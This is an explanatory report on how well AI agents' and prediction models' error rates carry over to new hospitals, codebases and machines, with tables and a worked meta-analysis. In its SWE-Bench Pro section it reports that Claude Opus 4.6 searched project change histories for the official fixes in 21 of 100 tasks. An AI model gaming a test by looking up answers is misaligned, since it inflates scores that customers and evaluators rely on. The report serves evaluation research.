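A cheaper configuration could reduce the agent's performance as much as the move to live notes. The agent normally runs its detection and grading steps three times, and another model settles any disagreements. Running them only once would save a hospital about one cent per note, but it lowered the F1 score on the older notes from 0.92 to 0.78.

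Gallifant and colleagues state that no phase of their work counts as external validation, because all of it took place in one health system. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) also tested their agent on a second hospital's records. The agent answers questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer whose treatment can generate hundreds of documents over many years. At the Technical University of Munich, its answers to 469 questions about 100 patients agreed with the experts' 80.1% of the time. Agreement was 84.9% when the team applied the same agent to 89 questions about 20 patients in MIMIC-IV, the American hospital database described earlier.

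The rise is surprising, since the language, record structure and local conventions had all changed. Easier American cases explain it better than the mix of simple and complex questions, which was similar at both sites and accounts for less than one percentage point of the rise. The American patients had a median of 29 documents each, compared with 50.5 in Munich, where the agent had done worse on the longest records. Almost three quarters of the simplest questions also had the same correct answer, "false".

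There may have been no real change, since the American result comes from only 20 patients and its 95% confidence interval runs from 77.8% to 91.2%. Moll and colleagues decline to call the test external validation, partly because they found these patients through intensive-care admissions instead of a cancer clinic.

The reference standard adds more uncertainty. In one Munich run, 115 answers differed from the experts' answers, but a senior haematologist judged only 57 to be outright errors, 33 of which were clinically significant. Another 39 were acceptable or ambiguous, and in 11 cases the experts' answer was wrong. Together, these last two groups make up 11% of all the questions, so a difference of five points between hospitals could easily come from how the experts prepared the reference answers.

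The same move had different effects on other ways of using the language model. Agreement rose from 71.5% in Munich to 79.2% on the American records when the software searched the records once and gave the model the results, but fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%, when the model received the full record. These differences could also be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that a new site will affect two agents built on the same model in the same way.

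### Coding agents on private software

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* tests whether agents can fix bugs and add features in real codebases. An agent succeeds if its change passes new tests for the feature and doesn't break anything that worked before. The benchmark has a public set of 731 tasks from open-source projects and a private set of 276 tasks from the unpublished code of 18 startups.

Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, copied Scale's private scores in September 2026. The table shows failure rates for the four models with the best private scores. Each model ran on both sets in the same harness, the software that lets a model read files and run commands.

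| Model | Failed on public code | Failed on private code | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 38.5% | 48.5% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 52.9% | 4.8 |
| Muse Spark | 45.0% | 55.3% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9% | 56.6% | 15.7 |

The failure rate rose by about 10 percentage points on average. The margins of error are 3 to 4 points on the public set and about 6 on the private one. The increase for Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore be due to chance, but the other three increases are probably real. GPT-5.4 fell from second best of the four to last, although the lower private scores are too close together to rank with confidence.

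These figures are hard to apply to an agent that errs in 3% of cases, since adding 10 percentage points would more than quadruple its error rate. An alternative is to compare the odds of failure (failures divided by successes), which were 1.2 to 1.9 times as high on private code. The same factors would raise a 3% error rate to between 3.6% and 5.5%, but there is no direct evidence that agents with low error rates respond this way.

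The private tasks may be harder, or the models may have seen some of the public code in training. An older test, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), offers some support for the second explanation. It gave one agent newly collected tasks from two groups of projects. The agent solved 23.0% of the tasks from projects that a well-known earlier benchmark had used and 18.9% of those from other projects, even though the other projects had less than a third as much code on average.

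Faulty tasks could also contribute to the gap. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the public set and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests check for details that the task description omits, so a correct solution fails. Others check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. If the private set has a different share of broken tasks, part of the gap comes from the tasks rather than the agents.

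Some agents may also have looked up the answers. According to Morph, a user of the harness behind these four results reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could search a project's change history for the official fix, and did so in 21 of 100 tasks. The harness's maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not published which version it used. A company's real bugs have no official fix in the history yet, so a score that depended on this would overstate how well the agent would work for any customer.

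Differences in how researchers run a test can look like differences between sites. In Scale's first results, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of public tasks and 14.9% of private ones, a fall of about 8 points. In a later run, it solved 41.8% of the public tasks. Comparing that figure with the old private score would suggest a fall of about 27 points. Scale's public results also mix runs limited to 50 turns with runs limited to 250.

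Changing the harness alone can affect an agent's solve rate as much as changing the code it works on. GPT-5.2 Codex solved 41.0% of the public tasks in Scale's harness but 56.4% in its developer's. A company that runs a tested model on its own code and in its own harness is therefore changing both from the test.

Newer models do much better on the public tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 89.9% of them in a vendor's test, but none of the newest models, including Opus 5.5, had a score on the private set when Morph checked. Scale released a second version of the benchmark in September 2026, but its 642 validated tasks are all public, so it can't show by itself how these models perform on private code.

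All of these tests probably miss the errors agents make when a request is ambiguous. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) explains that agents receive detailed descriptions of the required change because the benchmark does not test how well they resolve ambiguity. In a real company, an agent may get a one-line request and have to work out unwritten local conventions.

### Prediction models that agents build

An agent can also adapt to a new site by building a prediction model for it. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 medical tasks with four agents: Codex, a general coding agent; Autoresearch, which is Codex with instructions to try one improvement at a time; and two systems designed for automated research, AIDE and AI Scientist v2. All four used the same language model. Each made three attempts at each task, with up to 12 hours per attempt to write and train a model.

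These results measure the errors of models that the agents built. Once an agent has built its model, the model scores the patients, and no agent reads their charts or decides what to do. The results are therefore closer to the evidence on sepsis models in the previous section than to evidence on an agent that handles each case itself.

Five of the tasks used external validation. For each, Zhou and colleagues compared the score with that of a similar task where the training and test data came from the same population. A score of 0 means the predictions were uninformative, and 1 means they were perfect. The table also includes simple models the researchers built without an agent.

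| Task | What was new | Same test patients in both versions? | Score kept by simple models | Score kept by agents' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer recurrence or death | Patients from a clinical trial instead of a registry | No | 100% | 85–99% |
| Breast cancer death | Later years | Yes | 99% | 97–103% |
| Death after intensive care admission | Hospitals | Yes | 99% | 99–100% |
| Sepsis | Hospital | No | 52% | 41–63% |
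| Sepsis, with data on 500 local patients | Hospital | No | 65% | 34–67% |

The clearest result comes from the intensive-care task, where the models didn't need local data to predict deaths well. Both versions used the same test patients and differed only in whether the training data included other patients from the same hospitals. Leaving those other patients out barely changed the scores.

The sepsis result is harder to interpret because the ordinary version tested models on patients from two hospitals, while the external version tested them only on patients from the second. That hospital's cases may have been harder to predict even for a model trained there. The agents were probably not the main cause of the drop, since the simple models also lost about half their score.

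Training on data from 500 local sepsis patients didn't reliably help. Codex's average score rose from 0.23 to 0.30 and AIDE's from 0.17 to 0.22, but Autoresearch's fell from 0.27 to 0.25. AI Scientist v2 had only one valid attempt at each version, and those two attempts produced the table's extremes, 63% and 34%.

Calibration depended more on the attempt than on the hospital. In the intensive-care task, Autoresearch's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 0.27 in the ordinary version of the task and 0.01 at new hospitals, while AI Scientist v2's error rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The main reason was that agents sometimes submitted patients' ranks as if they were probabilities. They did this in only 14% of attempts across all tasks, but those attempts accounted for three quarters of the agents' extra calibration error compared with the simple models.

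A hospital that asks an agent to build a new model therefore takes this risk again, even if the agent has built good models elsewhere. Clearer instructions can reduce the risk. In a task to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the agents' average calibration error was 0.172 when the instructions specified only a high AUROC. It fell to 0.016 when the instructions also specified good calibration, with no loss of AUROC.

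Zhou and colleagues also checked 13 of the models that AIDE and AI Scientist v2 had built to raise hourly sepsis alarms. Three, all built by AIDE, used information from later in a patient's stay to set earlier predictions or alarms. This mistake would show up only in live use, where the later information isn't available yet.

### Industrial machines

Maintenance engineers face a similar problem when they use data from some machines to predict faults in others. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave agents 24 public datasets covering equipment such as bearings, batteries, jet engines and wind turbines. An agent had two hours to build a prediction program from one group of machines, and the researchers then ran the program on other machines. For three datasets without separate machines, they withheld some operating conditions from the agent and ran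 the program on those instead.

Each program's score was the share of a simple baseline's error that it removed. Programs by GPT-6 Astra, the best of the agents, removed an average of 43%. But 8.6% of them did worse than the baseline, as did 20.7% of those by GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model. Two runs by the same agent on the same dataset sometimes differed by more than 30 points, so a single bad result may not mean that the machine is unusually difficult.

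Chen and colleagues also had Astra implement 20 published methods, most of them from journal papers. Only 6 of the 30 resulting programs beat Astra's own design. The programs were often less accurate than the papers had reported. Three methods for identifying bearing faults had published accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9%, but their accuracy was 58% to 67% on bearings that were not in their training data, so the error rate rose from at most 0.3% to at least 33%.

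All three methods confused damage to the inner ring of one bearing with damage to the outer ring. The original tests may have included recordings from bearings also used in training, a known problem with another bearing dataset. However, Chen and colleagues couldn't obtain the original data split, so they may have misunderstood the original test procedure.

For jet engines, much of the gap came from how the papers defined the right answer. They capped an engine's remaining life at 125 flights or cycles of use, so the correct answer for an engine with 200 cycles left was 125. With this cap, three of the four methods had errors of 14 to 19 cycles, close to their published results. When Astra built the same methods to predict the true remaining life, they were off by 31 to 37 cycles on the same engines. The cap explains only part of the gap, because the error was still 25 to 34 cycles for engines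 with fewer than 125 cycles left.

In one dataset, most of the stronger agents used a shortcut much like the one in the hip X-rays. Researchers had introduced faults into several air-handling units (parts of a building's ventilation system) on the same schedule, so the time of a reading was enough to predict a fault. The test on unseen units didn't reveal the problem because those units shared the schedule. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount and reran the same programs, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less.

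The agents relied heavily on data from similar machines. Astra's average score was 44 when it could examine the data before choosing a design, and about 30 when it had only written descriptions. For well-known datasets, the designs made without data scored 8 to 12 points lower than Astra's own. For less familiar datasets, they scored 15 to 23 points lower, even after the researchers excluded datasets with shortcuts. The same agent is therefore likely to perform worse at a site with unusual equipment and no labelled data, but these tests can't show how much worse, because the agents still had labelled data when they carried out the designs.

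The table below compares the main results. The first four rows concern agents' own work, and the rest concern prediction programs that agents built.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallifant and colleagues | Notes, some reviewers | Agent, health system | F1 of 0.91–0.94 | F1 of 0.72–0.79 |
| Moll and colleagues | Hospital, language, patients | Agent, question templates | 80.1% agreement | 84.9% agreement |
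| Scale Labs, private scores from Morph | Codebases, tasks | Model, harness | 38.5–48.1% failed | 48.5–56.6% failed |
| *SWE-bench Goes Live!* | Familiar to less familiar projects | Agent, model | 77.0% failed | 81.1% failed |
| Zhou and colleagues, intensive-care deaths | Hospitals in the training data | Agents, test patients | Full score | 99–100% of it |
| Zhou and colleagues, sepsis | Hospitals in the training and test data | Agents, type of task | Full score | 41–63% of it |
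| Chen and colleagues, bearings | Test protocol, implementation | Published methods | 99.7–99.9% accuracy | 58–67% accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues, jet engines | Definition of remaining life | Published methods, engines | Off by 14–19 cycles | Off by 31–37 cycles |
| Chen and colleagues, ventilation | Clock times | Programs, machines | Scores of up to 86 | About 18 or less |

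## What other models' records can tell us about a new agent

An organisation adopting a new agent often has few results from that agent at other sites, or none. Prediction models have a much longer record, and it is tempting to borrow from it. The argument would run as follows:

1. Deployed prediction models lost accuracy at new sites, by amounts that researchers have measured.
2. The published cases are representative.
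3. The causes of those losses also affect agents.
4. A loss in AUROC can be turned into a change in error rate.
5. Therefore, the adopter should expect a new agent to lose a similar amount.

The measured losses range from nothing to about half of a model's ability to rank patients. Even if the rest of the argument held, there would be no single figure to apply to an agent.

### The move or the place

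Part of a measured loss may arise because the new site is harder for any model. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets that test models on new hospitals, cameras, codebases and other conditions. One example is software that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to find regardless of where the model was trained. To isolate the effect of the move, Koh and colleagues preferred to test two models on the same new data, after training one of the models on some data from the new place. They couldn't do this for every dataset. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

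| Task | What was new | Familiar conditions | New conditions | Same test data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | No |
| Animal species (F1 score) | Cameras | 47.0% | 31.0% | No |
| Completing lines of code | Codebases | 75.4% | 67.9% | No |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Laboratory batches | 39.8% | 29.9% | Yes |
| Finding heads of wheat | Regions | 63.3% | 49.6% | Yes |
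| Land use in satellite images (worst region) | Years | 48.6% | 32.3% | Yes |

In the last three rows, the models lost 10 to 16 percentage points on identical test data, so a harder place can't explain the loss.

Koh and colleagues studied records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. A model that predicted who had one did much worse in some locations, but training a model specifically on those locations didn't help. The team suspects the records there were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

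An agent will probably struggle at a site whose records are too poor for any model. But if an older model failed at a site because it had learned the quirks of another hospital's scanners, an agent that never trained on those scanners may do better.

### Which results get published

Publishing pressures can favour good results. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, reviewed 11 studies and thought there was likely a bias towards publishing positive findings. Some journals require external validation for any study that presents a new model. Van Calster and colleagues warn that this may lead authors to report one favourable setting and leave out others.

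Failures also attract attention. Epic's first sepsis model was an obvious target for study because hundreds of hospitals used it. Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets in which performance dropped a lot and left out others in which it didn't, such as reviews by new Yelp users and street scenes from new locations. We therefore can't use the average drop in their table to estimate how often moving a model to a new setting causes a drop.

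Both kinds of selection also make sites look more alike than they are. Suppose models lose 0.05 of AUROC on average at a new site, and the losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. If only the better half of the results are published, the average published loss is 0.01. If only the worse half are published, it is 0.09. In both cases, the standard deviation of the published losses is only 0.03, rather than 0.05.

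A single-site study can't show this variation. Anyone who took the first Michigan result for Epic's original sepsis model as typical would have been too pessimistic about most health systems in the later study.

Studies that test every model or site meeting a stated rule are better evidence. Gulati and colleagues did this for cardiovascular models, although they lacked the data to test most of their candidates. An adopter can likewise ask a vendor for results from every site, including any that stopped using the agent.

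### Whether agents lose accuracy for the same reasons

A sepsis model learns from a particular group of patients, so its developers can expect it to do worse on others. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that this expectation doesn't apply to general language models. These models learn from an enormous body of text, not from one hospital's patients, so almost any hospital's data is new to them. Kellogg and colleagues still expect performance to vary between populations in ways that are hard to predict. They think developers now fit these systems too closely to a site through prompts, context and workflows.

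The cancer-drug agent in the previous section may be an example, since in live use it did worst on the condition its developers had used to refine the prompts. But Kellogg and colleagues only argue the point and don't measure how much accuracy general models lose.

*Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It compares a model trained on 2.57 million patient records from Stanford with a general language model that read each record as a plain list of descriptions. Each model turned a patient's record into a set of numbers, which a simple classifier used to make predictions. On 15 tasks with Stanford patients, both approaches had an average AUROC of 0.769.

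The team then predicted death, hospital admission and 23 diseases in the UK Biobank, a study of volunteers in Britain. The Stanford model recognised only 16% of the medical codes. The language model did significantly better on 6 of the 25 outcomes and significantly worse on none. When the team gave it only the codes that the Stanford model recognised, it did better on just 2, so most of its advantage seems to have come from reading codes that the Stanford model didn't recognise. Both approaches used classifiers trained on British outcomes, so the study doesn't show how a language model would do with no local data.

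Models trained only on hospital records often perform worse at a new hospital, even when they are large and meant for many tasks. *FoMoH* (2025) tested a model trained at Stanford on patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York, fitting only the final prediction step to local patients. It did consistently worse than the same kind of model trained at Columbia, and worse than simpler models built for each task. Different recording habits may be part of the reason, since the average patient's record gained 118 distinct events a year at Columbia and 29 at Stanford. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes substantial drops in performance between institutions as routine for such models.

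A language model can lose its advantage if its developers train it further on a narrow dataset. Adiniaev and colleagues describe one such system, which classified people as having Alzheimer's disease, mild impairment or neither, partly from brain scans. Its accuracy was 94% on the research dataset it had trained on, and 86% and 89% on two others, so its error rate roughly doubled. In a second system, predictions of a cognitive test score explained 90% of the variation between people in the original dataset but only 25% in another. The review found these drops comparable to those of older image-recognition models. The first system's drop may be overstated, because its developers chose the best version using the same data on which they reported the 94%.

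General models can also use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text on questions designed to expose misleading associations, and the best model scored 37.9%. Current models probably do better, but broad training evidently doesn't remove the problem.

An agent has more parts that can fail than a sepsis model does. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent's performance depends on how well its language model works with its tools, its memory and its method of reading the screen. An agent that has practised on one airline's website may find that another's presents prices, seats and payment in a different order. A sepsis model doesn't face this problem, but an agent can do things a sepsis model can't, such as reading a help page or asking a colleague what an abbreviation means.

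The overlap in causes is therefore only partial:

| Cause | Prediction model trained at one site | Agent built on a general language model |
|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | More errors | More errors |
| Habits learned from one site's data | Common | Mainly through prompts, examples or further training |
| Different local rules | Usually needs new data or adjustment | May need only clear instructions |
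| Unfamiliar codes or wording | Often ignores them | Can often interpret them, but may guess wrongly |
| Missing or late records | More errors | More errors, unless it notices and asks |
| Different tools | Rarely matters | Can matter a great deal |

Agents are somewhat protected from the performance losses that come from learning one hospital's practices, but they are exposed to problems with tools and instructions that the older record hardly covers. These two differences are unlikely to cancel out.

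### One drop in AUROC, three different results

Even if an agent's losses matched those of prediction models, its error rate would be hard to predict from them because most were measured in AUROC. How much a given drop in AUROC changes the error rate depends on how common positive cases are and where the site sets its threshold.

Suppose a model's AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.75. For simplicity, assume that its scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for positive and negative cases. Three sites use the model in different ways:

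| Share of cases positive | How the site sets its threshold | Error rate at 0.85 | Error rate at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Midway between the two average scores | 23% | 32% |
| 5% | To catch 80% of positive cases | 26% | 44% |
| 5% | To flag 1% of negative cases | 5.0% | 5.5% |

The same loss adds 18 percentage points to the overall error rate at the second site but only about half a point at the third, even though the share of positive cases caught at the third site falls from 19% to 9%.

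Error rates can also change when AUROC doesn't. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, covering 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. A hospital that used a fixed risk threshold would have wrongly classed more and more patients as high risk. Over nine years at US veterans' hospitals, models of kidney injury also kept a stable AUROC of about 0.75 while increasingly overestimating risk.

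Many agents, such as those that issue refunds or edit files, don't rank cases by a score, so they have no AUROC. For these agents, only counts of right and wrong actions are useful, and most studies of prediction models don't report anything comparable.

The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that an agent's error rate is likely to vary between sites, so a good result at one site isn't enough to assume the same elsewhere. It doesn't support its own conclusion that a new agent will lose a similar amount.

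### Can anyone validate a model for good?

Van Calster and colleagues go further and argue that a prediction model can never be validated once and for all, because patients and the ways of measuring them differ between places and change over time. A successful test at one hospital in one year is evidence about that hospital in that year. They also argue that common rules of thumb, such as declaring a model valid if its AUROC exceeds 0.7, have no scientific basis.

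One example is a model that predicted death among hospital patients with Covid-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. On average, there were 65% as many deaths as the model predicted, with a 95% prediction interval of 23% to 189%, so even after 24 tests, a new hospital couldn't know whether the model would predict too many deaths or too few.

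A long record still has some value. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good, consistent results from tens of varied and recent settings would be reassuring, though never a guarantee. Adopters rarely need a guarantee, but they do need to know how surprising a bad result would be and how hard to look for one.

If a new site is comparable to *n* earlier ones, with nothing to suggest that it will be easier or harder, the chance that it will have the highest error rate in the group is 1/(*n* + 1). That is 20% after four sites and just under 5% after 20. If 20 earlier sites all had error rates between 2% and 4%, an adopter can be fairly confident that its own rate will stay below about 4%. This calculation doesn't hold if the new site is unusual, or if the vendor has changed the agent since the earlier sites measured it. Agents change often, so their records may go out of date faster than those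 of older models.

### Stronger models usually do better elsewhere too

A newer agent may have no record at other sites but much better test scores than its predecessor. How well those scores predict its error rate at a new site depends on how closely accuracy in familiar conditions tracks accuracy in new ones.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to recognise images, and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and new data. Models generally did worse on the new data, but those that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on new data. On many datasets the results fell almost exactly on a line, even though the models varied widely in design, size and length of training. Accuracy on familiar data explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on new data for satellite images from later years, and more than 99%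 for several new versions of a standard image test.

The line appears after a transformation. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home) + *b*.

Miller and colleagues showed that such a line can arise when the new conditions bring the categories closer together or scatter the cases more widely, as long as any other change is unrelated to what the models learned. In one simulation, they brought the categories 30% closer, which corresponds to *a* = 0.7. With *b* = 0, the formula gives the following error rates:

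| Error rate at home | Error rate elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 1.8 |
| 3% | 9.4% | 3.1 |
| 1% | 5.2% | 5.2 |

Better models make fewer errors in both places, and the gap between their two error rates shrinks in percentage points but grows as a ratio. If agents follow a similar pattern, a vendor's record of very low error rates could be a poor guide to an agent's error rate at a new site, even though the agent is still a better choice than a weaker one. Nobody has measured *a* and *b* for agents across real workplaces, so these figures illustrate the pattern but can't be used to estimate its size for agents.

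The clearest exception Miller and colleagues found was a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on slides from a new one. The hospitals stained and scanned their slides differently, and high accuracy on the familiar hospitals didn't show which models depended on those details.

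Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied the same slides. They retrained the last layer of each model for different lengths of time and pushed some versions to rely on different features. Beyond a certain point, versions that were more accurate on data like their training data were less accurate at the new hospital. They found similar reversals in four of five other datasets, and think earlier studies missed them by comparing too narrow a range of models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause a reversal.

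A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide a negative one within a large part of it. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The models' accuracy on the original four collections correlated strongly with their accuracy on the whole fifth collection (0.86). But the team found a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the fifth collection, in which the correlation was −0.60.

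A new model can do worse on most cases and still be more accurate overall, because gains on a minority of cases can outweigh losses on the rest. If it does 1 percentage point worse on 77% of cases and 20 points better on the other 23%, its overall accuracy rises by almost 4 points. An algorithm had searched for the subset that showed this reversal, so some reversal was to be expected, but the pattern also held for models that the search hadn't used and didn't appear in randomly chosen subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues originally described the positive correlation as "often" a result of lumping different cases together, but softened this to "can be" in the published abstract.

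*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests show a close linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar data and on new data because they leave out the changes that would make shortcuts fail. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the common assumption that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

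General models seem less prone to these reversals. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that handle both images and text, without training them on the task. In all five image datasets for which they give figures, models that were more accurate at home were also more accurate on the difficult subsets, with a correlation of 0.94 for chest X-rays. They caution that this doesn't show the models are robust, because the models may have seen both sets of images before, or neither, so neither set is clearly "home".

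A stronger general agent will probably make fewer errors at a new site than a weaker one. This gives adopters a reason to prefer it, but they can't work out its expected error rate from its general strength alone, and it may not do better on every kind of case. Rankings can also change, as GPT-5.4's apparently did between public and private code.

A site can also sometimes estimate an agent's accuracy before experts have checked any cases. Where models' accuracy on new data rises linearly with their accuracy on familiar data, the rate at which two models agree on the new data tends to track their accuracy on it. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when models relied on shortcuts, they agreed more often than their accuracy would usually predict. Two models that share a shortcut can give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers is better for finding doubtful cases than for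 estimating an error rate.

### Ranking the evidence

To estimate an agent's error rate at a new site, an adopter needs a centre (the most plausible rate) and a spread (how far the rate at one site may be from the centre). Different kinds of evidence can supply one, both or neither.

| Evidence, from most to least useful | What it can supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent at similar sites | A centre, and a spread if there are several sites | The agent may have changed since |
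| The same agent at other kinds of site | A rough centre after reweighting, and a rough spread | Rules, records and tools may differ |
| Similar agents at several sites | A rough spread | Their average error rate may not apply |
| Prediction models | A list of causes to check | Losses in AUROC don't convert into an agent's errors |

Similar sites rank first because models tend to do worse as cases differ more from those used to develop them. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scored how much each patient at a new hospital differed from the patients used to develop a model. Prediction error rose with dissimilarity at every test hospital, but more steeply at some than at others. Similarly, in the cardiovascular tests, models' performance fell less when experts judged the old and new patients to be alike.

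There is no agreed measure of how similar two sites must be for records from one to be a useful guide to the other. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* leaves open how much two hospitals' patients must overlap before adapting an existing model works better than training a new one. For an agent, a measure of similarity must also cover the sites' rules and tools. If most of an agent's errors come from using the record software, a distant hospital with the same software may be a better guide than one across town with different software.

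How useful a record is depends on its size as well as on how similar the site is. If an agent made one error in 50 checked cases at a very similar site, its true error rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 11%. Thousands of checked cases from several less similar sites may give a better central estimate. Estimating how much error rates vary between sites takes records from more than one site, however many cases staff check at each.

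Records from similar agents are most useful for estimating how much a new agent's error rate will vary between sites. If the error rates of three other claims-processing agents each varied twofold between insurers, a new agent's may well vary by a similar factor, even if its average is much lower. An organisation can also find shared weaknesses by combining its own agents' records. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one language model for three kinds of summary. Each kind receives too few reports of missing information to reveal a pattern, but the combined reports show that the errors occur when the input is too long. A fourth summarising agent built on that model would probably have the same fault.

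Prediction models come last because inferring an agent's mistakes from their scores requires so many assumptions. They still show which differences to look for and can be used to check an overconfident estimate. The error rate of even the improved version of Epic's sepsis model varied almost fourfold between health systems. Anyone who expects a new agent's error rate to be nearly the same everywhere needs evidence from that agent.

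## How to calculate an expected error rate for a new site

An adopter with results from several earlier sites can calculate a central estimate for its own site and a range around it. The range is usually wide, and the main way to narrow it is to test the agent on local cases.

### Every site has its own true rate

Suppose reviewers have checked 5,000 of an agent's cases at each of five hypothetical sites and found error rates of 2%, 3%, 3%, 5% and 8%. If the agent had the same true error rate everywhere, chance could hardly produce such large differences in samples of this size. The random-effects model, a standard tool for combining studies, assumes instead that each site has its own true rate and that these rates come from a common spread:

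true value at a site = average over sites + that site's own difference

measured value at a site = true value at that site + sampling error

The site differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. Checking more cases at a site reduces the sampling error but doesn't change τ.

The values in these equations are log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for an error rate *p*. A normal distribution fits plain percentages badly because error rates can't fall below zero and a few sites often have much higher rates than the rest. If the calculation below used percentages, it would give the next site a range from −3.1% to 11.5%. Log-odds can take any value and always convert back to a rate between 0 and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 4% to 8%.

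*Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of how common breathlessness is, used log-odds because most of its proportions were below 20% or above 80%. Log-odds also suit AUROC. In *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017) simulated a prediction model in 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients each. The AUROCs were often skewed across studies, and converting them to log-odds made their distribution much closer to normal. Nobody has shown the same for agents' error rates, so treating their log-odds as normally distributed is an assumption.

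### Five sites, worked through

The calculation for the five sites takes five steps:

1. Convert the rates to log-odds: −3.89, −3.48, −3.48, −2.94 and −2.44.
2. Take the average, −3.25, which converts back to an error rate of 3.7%.
3. Calculate the standard deviation, 0.56. The sampling error is negligible with 5,000 cases per site, so this is also the estimate of τ.
4. Divide it by √5 to get the standard error of the average, 0.25.
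5. Combine the two in the formula for the prediction interval:

average ± *t* × √(τ² + standard error²)

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t-distribution because five sites give only a rough estimate of τ. With 4 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of sites), *t* is 2.78 for a 95% interval. The result is −3.25 ± 1.71, or an error rate of 0.7% to 18%.

The 95% confidence interval for the average leaves out τ² and runs from 1.9% to 7.2%. It is a range for the agent's average error rate over many sites like these five. But an adopter wants to know the rate at one site, which may be far from the average even if the average is known exactly.

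Published research often reports only the narrower confidence interval. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) examined 479 meta-analyses of medical treatments that had a statistically significant average effect and some variation between studies. In 72% of them, the prediction interval included no effect or the opposite effect. A treatment that works on average could therefore fail in the next setting, and an agent with an acceptable average error rate could likewise have an unacceptable one at the next site.

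The same model gives the chance that a new site's error rate will exceed any limit the adopter cares about. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting such probabilities alongside the interval. For the five sites, the chance of an error rate above 5% is about 32%, and the chance of one above 10% is about 8%. These figures are often easier to use in a decision than a range from 0.7% to 18%.

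As a check, the 1/(*n* + 1) rule from the previous section gives the new site a 17% chance of having the highest rate of all. The model gives a 13% chance of a rate above 8%, so the two roughly agree.

### What narrows the range

The next table repeats the calculation with more sites and with more similar ones, keeping the average at 3.7%.

| Earlier sites | Differences between sites (τ) | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a new site |
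|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.9–7.2% | 0.7–17.7% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.5–5.5% | 1.0–12.8% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 2.9–4.8% | 1.2–11.5% |
| 100 | 0.56 | 3.4–4.2% | 1.3–10.6% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 2.7–5.2% | 1.6–8.4% |

Going from 5 sites to 20 improves the prediction interval a lot, mostly because it gives a better estimate of τ. Going from 20 to 100 changes the interval little, because the sites still differ as much as before. Five sites that differ half as much give a narrower interval than 100 sites with the original differences.

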